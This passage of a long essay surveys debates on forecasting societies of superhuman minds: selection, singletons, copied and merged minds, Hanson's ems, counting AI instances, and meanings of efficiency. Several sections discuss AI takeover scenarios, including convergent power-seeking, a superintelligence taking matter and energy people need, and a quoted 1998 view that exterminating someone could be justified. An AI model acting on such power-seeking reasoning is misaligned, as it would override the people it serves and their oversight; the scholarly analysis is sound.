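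Vinge gave a reason to doubt that the winners would simply replace the losers. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, he pointed out that very different types of bacteria can exchange genes. Almost two billion years ago, oxygen poisoned the air for some bacteria and drove them from the open surface, but they survive elsewhere and their genes remain available. He described bacterial evolution as a competition "in which little is ever lost". Business corporations compete in a similar way, since a bankrupt firm's employees and knowledge can move to another firm.

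Vinge expected many post-human minds to merge for large tasks, divide again for smaller ones, and share what they knew, so a mind that lost to another might continue as part of the winner. Selection would still favour useful methods and ideas, but a forecaster could no longer ask which minds would become common, because there would be no stable set of minds to count.

Hanson's argument would not apply to a single dominant agent. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making agency at the top a *singleton*. A singleton could decide who may reproduce, make exact copies of itself, and destroy any copy that had changed. This could lead to lock-in, in which one set of values remains stable for a very long time, even if others would have spread faster in open competition. Bostrom accepted that economic reasoning would help predict how several competing superintelligences would behave, but he suspected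 that there would be only one.

In his 1998 contribution, Sandberg thought that one group was unlikely to dominate. Its technology would have to be unstoppable, even by opponents who hid or who infiltrated the group. The group would also have to be far enough ahead to prevent rival projects, able to detect them, and willing to use its power against desperate opponents. The United States did not achieve such dominance with nuclear weapons, although for four years it was the only country that had them. Sandberg also expected superintelligence to follow years of research by competing groups, so no group would get very far ahead.

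His argument depends on the speed of the takeoff. A six-month lead matters little if rivals need ten years to build a powerful system, but it could be decisive if a machine can go from human to far superhuman ability in a week. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in late 2008. Hanson expected many projects to improve together by trading and copying advances, while Yudkowsky thought one system might improve itself so fast that the others couldn't keep up. A forecaster has to take a position on this question before deciding whether selection is useful for prediction.

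### "None of these principles survive"

Yudkowsky rejected most of this kind of reasoning in his contribution to the 1998 symposium. He argued that people who ask how the singularity will alter the world start with their ordinary assumptions and imagine one change. Those assumptions, he said, come from observing what is normal. He traced what is normal back to evolution, the large-scale laws of physics, and game theory as it applies to mortals, and wrote that "none of these principles survive."

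Yudkowsky argued that evolution sometimes produces better designs than people do but could not compete with a superintelligent designer, which would override whatever evolution had produced. In his view, everyday physics is wasteful. A basketball in flight contains an enormous number of particles that could serve as parts of a quantum computer, but they only trace out a simple curve. A superintelligence would turn the ball into a computer and simulate the flight with a tiny part of it, so neither basketballs nor their familiar behaviour would remain. Game theory describes agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, and he doubted that there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one distinct agent.

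He therefore required anyone who argued about life after the singularity to be able to program the argument into an AI that started with no assumptions. When he asked himself what that life would be like, he answered "Mu", a word used in Zen Buddhism to reject a question.

This objection is strongest against predictions that implicitly rely on human nature. Someone who expects superhuman minds to have families, seek status or get bored must explain why a mind that did not evolve as people did would do any of these things. The objection is also a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because selection requires several agents that compete for something scarce.

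This objection is much weaker against Nielsen's limits, which come from the most basic laws of physics. Even a computer made from a basketball must obey the speed of light. Convergent instrumental goals also come close to passing Yudkowsky's test. The claim that an agent can do more with more energy does not depend on human psychology, and it could be explained to a machine that had never heard of people.

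In 1998 Yudkowsky broke his own rule by making predictions about what superhuman minds would do. He wrote that the Earth and Sun might be "reshaped into computing elements". He also predicted that such minds would be better than people at working out what is truly good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated someone, he thought, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim would agree if upgraded to their level. He admitted that this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that he could be "suicidally wrong" if they do not.

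Yudkowsky's later work departs from this position. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. He imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the city. Arbital calls this state Vingean uncertainty and explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

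Yudkowsky also stopped expecting greater intelligence to bring better goals. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that if companies build superhuman AI with anything like present methods, the result will be what The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls "the end of life on Earth." They do not claim to know how it would happen. Their *Resources for Introduction* describes the book's introduction as being about "hard calls and easy calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot tea will melt, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will go. Yudkowsky and Soares consider human extinction an easy call.

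The man who had answered "Mu" in 1998 was thus making one of the most definite predictions anyone has made about superintelligence. It combines several arguments that critics had used against Vinge. It holds that the machine would not have the goals its makers intended, that almost any goal would give it a use for the matter and energy people need, and that it would be able to take them.

It is less clear that this is an easy call. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the argument depends on matters nobody has settled. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, given its title, should be full of evidence but is not. They have an interest in the dispute, since they run an AI company and their critics accuse them of endangering the world, but they do identify a real difference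 from chess. Superintelligences have no record like a chess program's rating, so people have to judge the prediction by its premises. Gallow's work bears directly on one premise, because if power and resources are less useful for most goals than Yudkowsky and Soares assume, more kinds of superintelligence might leave people alone.

The four grounds support different kinds of prediction, and the more specific ones depend on assumptions that are harder to check:

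| Ground | What it can predict | How specific it is | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical limits | What no mind will do, such as send a message faster than light | Exact about what is impossible, almost silent about institutions | If present physics is wrong, or a mind finds a way to avoid the problem |
| Goals | Which state the world will approach | Potentially very specific, but often only an abstract description | If nobody knows the goal, cannot work out what best achieves it, or several minds compromise |
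| Convergent instrumental goals | General aims, such as survival, more options and perhaps expansion through space | Moderate about aims, vague about methods and timing | If the goal is local or easily satisfied, or seeking power would reduce the agent's options |
| Selection and competition | Which traits will become common among many minds | Statistical, with little to say about any one mind | If one agent controls reproduction, minds merge freely, or conditions change too quickly |

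## Whether human concepts would describe the societies that follow

Hanson's argument from selection requires counting minds, and Vinge doubted there would be a stable set of minds to count. The same doubt applies to almost every social forecast. Someone who predicts the population, the average wage or the winner of an election in 2100 assumes there will still be persons, jobs and votes then. If there are none, a better forecasting method will not help, because the prediction will be neither right nor wrong.

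Social change has made words obsolete before. A clerk in England in 1300 might have asked how many days a week the villeins of Chelsea, peasants bound to the land, would work for their lord in 2000. People still lived and worked in Chelsea in 2000, but none of them was a villein. The clerk's words for house, debt, marriage and thief would still have served him well enough, and he could have learned the rest in conversation. A society of superhuman minds might likewise make only some of our words obsolete. But if most of our social vocabulary depends on one assumption, those words could all stop applying at once.

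### Minds without fixed edges

The most likely such assumption is that each body has one mind, which lives one continuous life and never splits or merges with another. Officials rely on this when they give each adult one ballot, and judges rely on it when they jail the person who committed a crime. Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that strongly superhuman minds would not fit this assumption. They would communicate at many bandwidths, some far higher than speech. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand.

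Vinge thought a future ethics might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth between them. Limited bandwidth is part of what separates people now. Speech between two people carries roughly 40 bits a second, while some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain, which we count together as one person.

This rule would be hard to apply. Suppose mind A has a very fast link to B, and B has one to C, but A and C can exchange only short messages. Under the rule, A and B are one self, and so are B and C, but A and C are two. An official issuing ballots to them would need a further rule to decide how many to issue.

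Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought depended on isolated, unchanging minds. This seems too sweeping, because pain may be bad even if nobody can say where the mind that suffers it ends. The concepts of theft, promise and deserved punishment are more likely to stop applying, because they require one self to have a claim on another, or a later self to answer for what an earlier one did.

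Change over time raises a similar difficulty. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person", so anyone who wanted to live forever would have to become something much greater. He wondered what fellow-feeling the later mind could have for the earlier one. In a post that Finney and colleagues include, he compared the later mind to a child and the earlier one to the four-cell embryo the child came from. He thought the change was too great to call the child just an enhanced embryo, even though the child includes everything the embryo was.

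His comparison also shows that a concept can start or stop applying gradually. An embryo slowly develops into a child, who has friends and wishes that the embryo lacked. The weakness of the analogy is that an embryo has no mind, while people already have one. Hanson could answer that the change from no understanding to understanding happens only once.

In a 1996 essay for a British science fiction convention, Vinge compared post-human minds with bacteria and corporations, partly because individual bacteria and corporations have weak boundaries, whereas animals have a strong sense of where the self ends. Bacteria swap genes so freely that the lines between their species almost disappear, and Vinge suggested thinking of them all as a library of four billion years of solutions. Corporations can grow by buying a rival or shrink by selling a division.

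Vinge imagined a worldwide system of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. A node would have a recognisable identity mainly while its links to the others were slow. When a large mind divided, the parts might be "smaller souls" of merely human size. Vinge thought such a world need not be cruel, but he still found it frightening, because most people's lives rest on the idea of a persistent self.

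Alexander Chislenko reached a similar conclusion in the 1998 symposium. He expected cheap, rich communication to make the idea of a fixed identity obsolete. He thought lasting individuals would give way to "teleological threads", chains of temporary systems in which each system creates the next for some new purpose. He advised anyone who found this threatening to think of themselves as a process rather than a fixed thing. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer and keeps moving. Unlike Sandberg's "prediction horizon", the term draws attention to the concepts available to the observer.

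### A thousand copies for an afternoon

A small example lets us check these claims one word at a time. Ada is an upload. At noon an employer makes 1,000 copies of her, each with all her memories, and they work until five o'clock while Ada takes the afternoon off. The job pays $2 an hour, so each copy earns $10 and together they earn $10,000. Her town also holds an election that afternoon. At five, the employer either deletes the copies or merges them with Ada into one mind that remembers everything they did.

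The answers depend on what makes someone the same person:

- *The copy view.* Every running copy is a separate person from the moment it starts.
- *The pattern view.* A person is a pattern of memory and character, which can exist in many places at once, as a novel exists in many printed copies.
- *Parfit's view.* In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is psychological connection, through memory, intention and character. It comes in degrees, and one person can have it with many later ones.

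Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but damages the traveller's heart, so he will die within days. Parfit thought dying while the replica lives on was about as good as ordinary survival. He compared the traveller to someone who takes a sleeping pill and will not remember the half hour before falling asleep.

| | Copy view | Pattern view | Parfit's view |
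|---|---|---|---|
| Persons at 3 p.m. | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 in ordinary speech, but the number settles little |
| Votes, at one per person | 1,001 | 1 | Whatever a sensible rule allows |
| Wages | 1,000 wages of $10 | One wage of $10,000 | $10,000 for 5,000 hours of work, with a rule to say who gets it |
| Deaths if the employer deletes the copies | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 endings, each about as bad as forgetting an afternoon |
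| Deaths if the employer merges them | 1,000 or none, depending on whether one can survive as part of another person | 0 | No serious loss if the memories remain |

*Wage* is the easiest word to repair. The employer owes $10,000 on every view of who the copies are, and a contract signed before noon can specify which account receives it. Limits on working hours need more thought. If all the copies are Ada, she worked 5,000 hours in one afternoon, over 100 times a legal limit of 48 hours a week. Legislators could apply the limit to each copy separately.

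*Population* also remains usable if statisticians state the time of the count. The town has one Ada in the morning, 1,001 in the afternoon and one again in the evening, for an average of about 209 over the whole day.

The concept of a *vote* would have to change more, since anyone rich enough could win an election by copying herself just before the polls opened. The town could give each original one vote and divide it among her copies. But then one of a thousand copies would still have only a thousandth of a vote after living independently for twenty years. Officials would have to decide when a copy had become different enough to deserve its own vote, and there is no natural date for that.

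*Death* is the hardest concept to apply. When people die now, their experience ends, their memories disappear and their heirs inherit, all at about the same time. Deletion separates these events. A court can easily rule that each copy's $10 goes to Ada. But suppose that at four o'clock, an hour before the deletion, one of the copies decides she wants to go on living. Ada had agreed to the deletion at noon, before this copy existed separately. Judges could decide whether the agreement binds the copy, but their ruling would not settle whether she has reason to dread being deleted.

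Merging raises a further problem. After a single afternoon, the merged Ada remembers 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half working years. If she does this 250 times, she will have more than 600 years of working experience and may have little in common with the woman who began, though her history still leads back to one person. If she also merges with other people and exchanges memories with a million more, no official can divide votes or property by tracing each mind to its original. A new rule can usually deal with copying, because each copy descends from one mind. Unlimited merging is the hardest part of Vinge's case to answer because it leaves no single line of descent to trace.

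### Ordinary economics for unusual people

Hanson built the most detailed argument that social science would still apply around copying. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that people can cheaply make uploads, which he calls ems, and run them at different speeds. He then takes standard results from physics, economics, psychology and other fields and asks, topic by topic, what they imply for a world of such beings. Where he has to choose a number, he picks the likeliest value or a simple one. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. His main predictions include the following:

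- *Clans.* All copies of one human form a clan. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that a clan might have billions or even trillions of members.
- *Wages.* Employers can copy workers whenever they need more, so almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of running an em.
- *Work.* Ems may work 12 hours of each day they experience. Most are mentally 50 or older, when their productivity peaks. Much of the work falls to "spurs", copies that end or retire after a short task.
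- *Speed.* The typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human. Two such ems can talk normally only if they are within about 15 kilometres, since a signal's round trip over that distance takes a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth.
- *Growth.* The economy doubles every month, and the whole era lasts a year or two. After two years at that rate, output would be about 17 million times as large.

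Hanson expects clans, groups of ems (emulated human minds) copied from the same person, to take over much of the role of individuals in finance, politics and legal liability. He thinks one vote per em would work badly and votes weighted by speed might work better, though officials would have to monitor everyone closely. Ems could save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, so an em restored after an accident might lose only a few minutes of memory. He expects ems to regard the end of a spur, a copy made for a short task, as an experience they choose not to remember, which is close to Parfit's view. An em who found the idea unbearable would make no spurs and would probably lose work to one who did not mind.

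This is good evidence that a society can be very strange and still have wages, cities, marriages and status. But Hanson assumes that brains are too complicated for anyone to reorganise beyond small adjustments, and he discusses merging minds only briefly, as a variation. He therefore leaves out the change that worried Vinge most. Ems are mostly faster people, which Vinge considers only weak superhumanity. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) likewise calls the book too conservative for later eras in which more unusual minds may dominate.

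### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, published ten criticisms on Econlib (2016). In the most damaging one, Caplan says he thinks employers who could copy a few humans out of billions would choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who want little for themselves. What psychologists know about ordinary people would then be a poor guide to ems. In 1993, Vinge had imagined similar minds working inside larger systems, so dedicated that they would be put in a mental hospital today.

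Caplan also expects owners to enslave ems and threaten them with pain or death. Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that such threats seem to help only with routine physical work. In a second round on Econlib (2016), Caplan answered that the research behind the second claim is about workers who can quit, and pointed to the scientists who quickly built Stalin's atomic bomb in fear of execution. He added that because so many ems would be copies of the same few people, employers would know very accurately how productive each one should be, and so would rarely punish one for missing an impossible target.

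Hanson's other answer, which he repeats in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so people would be unlikely to volunteer unless they expected others to treat their ems as human. This is a good point about the first volunteers, but their expectations would give less protection to their copies once someone else controls them.

The two men also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and a random number generator chose pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 (*Hanson's Predictions*, Bet On It). Caplan judged the book 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from Caplan's own comments and attributed half of that to Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Caplan maintains that the whole analysis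 depends on whose brains people emulate, and that no standard academic theory covers that. Five pages are a small sample, and nobody can yet compare their predictions with events. But if one missing premise could overturn even a third of the book's predictions, their detail doesn't show that they are reliable.

Caplan was most scornful of the monthly doubling of the economy, which he thought zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent. He wrote that even if ems arrive, one in a million would be a generous estimate of its probability. Hanson answered that growth rates had jumped enormously twice before, despite similar obstacles.

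Caplan also doubted that humans could safely live on their investments. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 per cent a year, because ems live so fast. His figures imply about 100 generations in each human year. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

Hanson and Caplan could argue about this entirely in ordinary economic language, which supports Hanson on the question of concepts. They disagree about whether ems would be employees or slaves, but each understands what the other means. But one of Caplan's complaints is about meaning. He accuses Hanson of quietly deciding that ems are as human as anyone else, and of saying very little about the biological humans who would own most of the wealth. Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis.

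How we define "person" can change whether a society counts as rich or poor. Suppose that 10 billion humans and 10 trillion ems produce $1,000 trillion a year. Average output is $100,000 a person if only humans count, which would make this a rich world, but about $100 if ems count too, which would make it a desperately poor one. Economists cannot choose between these figures by measuring output more carefully, because they first have to decide who belongs in the population.

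### Firms that nobody understands

Sullivan thought people already lived among minds like those Vinge described. In a post that Finney and colleagues included, he compared the Western economy to the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-changing beings who freely exchange thoughts. Companies in Silicon Valley form, dissolve and recombine. During the Second World War, much of the economy turned into one machine for making weapons, and most of that machine dissolved afterwards. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on more work than any one person could do.

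Sullivan concluded that direct links between brains would transform individuals, but that "above the human level not much would change." Groups would train their members more cheaply and find the right thinker for each job more easily, using the same type of process as firms and markets do now.

Economists describe these structures without understanding everything inside them. They can explain why the price of copper rose without following every buyer's reasoning. Company law also shows that people can write workable rules for merging and dividing. When two companies merge, the new one typically takes over their debts and contracts, and judges do not need to decide whether either original company survives in it.

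Company mergers are a less helpful precedent when the members of a society themselves merge. Lawyers need not worry much about whether a company survives a merger, because nobody thinks that a company feels anything and because there are people behind it. Its owners receive shares in the new company, and its employees keep or lose their jobs. If those people also merged into one another, a court would have no separate owners to whom it could assign the shares. An economist might still record prices and output, but could not easily say who had gained.

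### Counting digital minds

Philosophers have started to revise some of these concepts. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines what people would owe to digital minds with moral standing. Such minds might reproduce very quickly, live cheaply and experience far more in an hour than a person does. Some might be "super-beneficiaries", which gain much more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. If digital minds could copy themselves freely, a society that gave each one an equal vote and a basic income would soon leave humans with a very small share of the votes and income. Shulman and Bostrom call for new norms and institutions, and for planning which kinds of minds to create. They do not conclude that people may ignore these minds.

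Before anyone can apply such norms, someone has to decide what counts as one mind. Present AI systems raise this question in a simple form. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a large file of numbers that a company can run on many machines at once. Suppose that a company runs one model on 10,000 sets of chips, which together hold a million conversations. In each conversation the model has produced 700 words or parts of words, and each of these took one run through the network, called a forward pass. If there are any minds here, there could be:

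- one, if the mind is the model;
- 10,000, if it is the model as it runs on a particular set of chips;
- a million, if it is a conversation;
- 700 million, if it is a single forward pass.

In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin call this the individuation problem. They report that Birch (2025) considers only forward passes and physical implementations plausible candidates for consciousness. Register (2025) looks for coherent desires or values in order to identify beings whose interests might matter morally. Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single, clearly correct answer, and that a model might host several kinds of minds.

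They also examine personas, the recognisable characters that a model can adopt. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two options they compare. A mind might be a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps the same persona, or all such stretches across different conversations. They regard the evidence as preliminary. The same paper mentions six ways of framing an AI's self, including as a lineage of models and as a character, so there are more options than the count above suggests.

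Lawyers need an answer sooner, because they have to know whom to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. It proposes counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent, so seventeen instances with one plan and the same information could be a single agent. On a rough application of this test, Ada's copies would all be one agent at noon, and the copy who decided to go on living might become another at four o'clock. But the paper warns that behaviour can mislead, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

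*When Should We Protect AI? (2026)* is about welfare and uses a different unit. It treats each running instance as a separate subject, though instances that share information might form a larger whole, and a major update may create a new subject. The seventeen instances could therefore be one agent in a lawsuit and seventeen subjects in a decision about suffering. These answers are compatible, just as a firm with seventeen partners can be a single defendant even though each partner feels pain separately. Much of the repair may involve replacing *person* with several narrower words, each suited to one purpose.

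Some purposes may not require counting individuals at all. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring the cognitive work of digital minds by the number of basic computations they perform, instead of deciding where each mind begins and ends. Ada's copies did 5,000 hours of work that afternoon whichever theory of identity is correct, and merging them afterwards does not change the total, so the measure would still work in a society of minds that constantly merged and divided. But the same amount of computation could belong to thousands of separate minds or to one enormous one, so a government deciding whom to consult or protect would still have to choose what to count as an individual.

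## What "efficient" means when a superintelligence sets the standard

Measuring efficiency means comparing results with losses, so someone must first decide which results are worth having and which losses count. People often imagine a superintelligent economy as one that does everything more efficiently than today's, but if superhuman minds make those decisions, or if nobody does, "efficient" may not mean what a human reader expects.

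### Three kinds of efficiency

Engineers define efficiency as useful output divided by input, so it depends on what people count as useful and what they count as input. An old-fashioned light bulb turns roughly 5 per cent of its electricity into visible light and the rest into heat, which makes it inefficient as a lamp. For a farmer who uses the same bulb to warm newly hatched chicks, it is nearly 100 per cent efficient, because even the light becomes heat when the walls absorb it. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity because it takes the rest from the outdoor air. This is described as "300 per cent" efficiency because people count only the electricity as input, since they don't pay for the heat in the air.

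Economists often use "efficient" to mean *Pareto efficient*, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Pareto efficiency is not a measure of fairness. If one person owns all the food and would be worse off with any less of it, the arrangement is Pareto efficient even if everyone else is starving.

Pareto efficiency depends on who counts as a party. Suppose a factory pollutes a river. A filter would cost its owner $100, and the pollution costs a village downstream $500. Doing without the filter is efficient if only the factory and its customers count, but not if the villagers count too, because they could pay the owner $200 to install one and both sides would gain. Adding a party can also make an inefficient outcome efficient. Two farmers who could both profit from ploughing an unused meadow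 will think it wasteful to leave it alone, but if the hares that live there count, ploughing it makes somebody worse off.

A superintelligence that wants as much computing power as possible would have a use for every kilogram of matter, so taking any away would make it worse off. A world in which it owns everything is therefore Pareto efficient. A world in which people own everything they have a use for and the superintelligence owns the rest is also Pareto efficient, so the criterion gives no basis for choosing between the two.

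An agent has *instrumental efficiency* relative to an observer when the observer can never reliably name an action that would serve the agent's goals better. Whether an agent is efficient in this sense also depends on the goal and the observer. A chess program may be efficient at winning but hopeless at giving a child an enjoyable game. It may also be efficient relative to a beginner but not to a grandmaster who can study the position for hours.

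### Apparent waste as a clue

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains the idea by analogy with share prices. If everyone could tell that a $100 share would be worth $110 next month, investors would buy it now, and the price would rise until the predictable profit disappeared. The price can still be wrong, and it may halve next week, but someone with only public information cannot reliably tell whether it is too high or too low.

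The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence's beliefs. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people should not expect to know that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. If they had a good argument for this, the superintelligence could use it to correct its estimate.

Efficiency also applies to actions. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a machine whose goal is to have as many paper clips as possible will follow a plan that yields a million, and a listener thinks of one that yields two million. If the machine is efficient relative to the listener, it will not follow the forecaster's plan unless the listener's plan has a hidden flaw or the forecaster's plan yields more than either person realised.

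If an observer is sure that an agent is efficient, apparent waste is evidence that the observer has missed something. If a superintelligence needed a great deal of energy but built no solar panels in the Sahara, the observer should conclude that sunlight there is harder to collect than it looks, that the superintelligence has a better source of energy, or that it wants the desert left alone.

But the observer first needs a reason to believe that the agent is efficient. According to Arbital, no known agent is instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity, except in very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. Even share prices are only a partial precedent, because a market sets prices but does not choose between plans. For example, nobody can spend $100 million on a market and get a nuclear power station design that no engineer could improve.

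Companies are not efficient in this sense either. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. The mistake lasted that long because investors could not make money by correcting it themselves.

A reader of the entry argued that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew about, and by definition it would be better than people at predicting its own errors, so people could not know about a bias it had left uncorrected. The weak point of this argument is its definition of superintelligence, because a mind can be far better than people in practically every field and still be worse at a few tasks, which might include noticing a particular kind of error.

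Another reader objected that very little depends on a machine being smarter than people in *every* way. It could transform an economy, or do great harm, while still making mistakes that people could spot. This seems right, and it makes the share-price analogy risky during a transition. A machine might run a country's power grid better than any human team but prepare badly for a kind of frost missing from its training data. Engineers who assumed that there was a good reason for every odd decision would fail to correct the mistakes.

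### A mistake or an unfamiliar purpose

When an outsider does not know whether an agent is efficient, apparent waste could be a mistake or could serve an unfamiliar purpose, and watching the agent may not settle which. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Even assuming that the agent acts as well as it can, they found that many different goals fit the same behaviour. Complete indifference fits any behaviour, because an agent with no preference between outcomes cannot choose a worse one.

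Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because an agent that valued everything twice as much would make the same choices. More observation can remove some of the rest. Someone who goes to the only café in town every day may love its coffee or may just like to sit near the window, and an observer can find out which by watching what she does when a second café opens.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. They did not assume that the agent acts as well as it can. They described an agent by a reward R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and blind spots. If π stands for the agent's behaviour in every situation, then

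p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose that a machine leaves the Moon untouched. At least three trivial explanations fit this and everything else it does:

- The reward favours exactly what the machine does, and the planner always picks the action with the highest score.
- The reward penalises exactly what the machine does, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest score.
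- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner ignores it.

The machine may instead want to use the Moon and have made a mistake. The observer cannot rule this out by watching longer, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the machine would do in every possible situation.

Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation that fits, which they can define as the one with the shortest computer program. But the trivial explanations are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. An explanation that people would find reasonable, with particular desires and particular weaknesses, is likely to be longer. One can also reverse every score in the reward and make the planner reverse them back. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that tries to help from one that tries to do harm and always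 fails. (These lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.)

People understand one another despite this because they share assumptions. If a man runs along a platform and swears as the train leaves, onlookers conclude that he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann think any observer needs such assumptions and cannot get them from behaviour alone. People may have no reliable assumptions about a superhuman mind with a very different origin. The theorem is only about behaviour, so they could look for other evidence, such as how engineers trained the mind and what happens inside it when it makes a decision.

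The result matters more for judging efficiency than for prediction. An observer could predict everything a machine would do without knowing its goals, but still could not say whether it was using the Moon efficiently.

### A basketball in flight

Yudkowsky's example of "hideously wasteful" physics in 1998 was the basketball in flight, with its septillions of potential computing elements. His count is about right. A basketball weighs some 600 grams and contains roughly 7 × 10²⁵ atoms, or 70 septillion, but its path is simple. If we ignore the air, its height after t seconds is

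h = h₀ + vt − ½gt²,

where h₀ is its starting height, v its upward speed at the start and g the acceleration due to gravity. A pocket calculator can work this out almost instantly.

Yudkowsky thought that turning the ball into a computer would free an "octillion teraflops", or 10³⁹ operations a second. Known physics does not rule out this figure. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. But nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to that limit, and one that did would be as hot as a nuclear explosion.

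Calling the ball wasteful assumes that its purpose is to compute. The players want a ball that bounces and that they can throw to each other, and they don't need it to calculate where it will land. If computation were the standard for everything, a sleeping cat would be wasteful too.

Yudkowsky's answer to this, in the same essay, was that he could not work out what the ultimate good was, so he aimed for greater intelligence, which would help in finding it. If computing power is useful for almost any goal, almost any agent has a good reason to turn spare matter into computers. But this does not show that the ball is spare. Someone whose goals include playing basketball would give up something she wants if she let a machine turn the ball into a computer.

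### Waiting for a colder universe

Even when everyone agrees that computation is the goal, it can be hard to tell what is efficient. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed the *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the way some animals, such as snails, sleep through the summer. Under this hypothesis, advanced civilisations may be sleeping until the universe cools and computation takes less energy, which would explain why astronomers have not seen them.

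The hypothesis relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information into surroundings at temperature T:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero.

| Surroundings | Minimum energy per bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room, 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
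| Deep space today, about 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules | 3.5 × 10²² |

A computer that gives off its heat into deep space could therefore erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one in a warm room, without waiting. A refrigerator would not help, because running it uses at least as much energy as it saves. But the universe cools as it expands, and each tenfold fall in temperature gives a further tenfold gain. Sandberg and his co-authors calculated that a civilisation could gain a factor of about 10³⁰ by waiting until the universe is as cold as it will get. That would take more than a trillion years, compared with the universe's current age of about 14 billion years.

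Hanson, the physicist Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett, a physicist who helped found the theory of computing with minimal energy, disputed this in a 2019 comment in Foundations of Physics. When a computer erases a bit, it has to move disorder elsewhere. The formula gives the energy needed to move that disorder into the surroundings as heat. But the universe today contains plenty of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and this matter can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased.

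Imagine a computer whose memory is full of useless data, next to a large stock of blank memory. The computer can swap used memory for blank, and each blank bit clears one used bit whether the universe is warm or cold. Waiting does not add to the stock and may even reduce it, because stars keep burning their fuel and distant galaxies move out of reach. If Bennett and his co-authors are right, as they seem to be, a civilisation that slept to compute more later would gain nothing.

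The two papers give the civilisation the same goal, but sleeping is extremely efficient in one and pointless in the other. If astronomers found a sleeping civilisation that was instrumentally efficient relative to us, it would presumably have thought of Bennett's objection too. We should suspect that it knew something we did not, or that it wanted something other than computation. If we could not assume it was efficient, we would also have to consider that it had made a mistake.

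### Who receives the return

People argue about efficiency mostly in terms of money. In 1998, Sandberg listed economic return among the limits on rapid progress, because a technology that few people can afford makes less profit. Vinge answered that during a slide into the singularity, such arguments would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return."

Suppose a new chip would cost $100 billion to develop and people would pay only $20 billion for it in total. A firm that sells to people would not develop it. But if machines ran their own businesses and could earn an extra $300 billion with the chip, they would profit from developing it even if no person ever used one. Sandberg's limit therefore holds only while the customers are people or the machines' profits depend on selling something to people.

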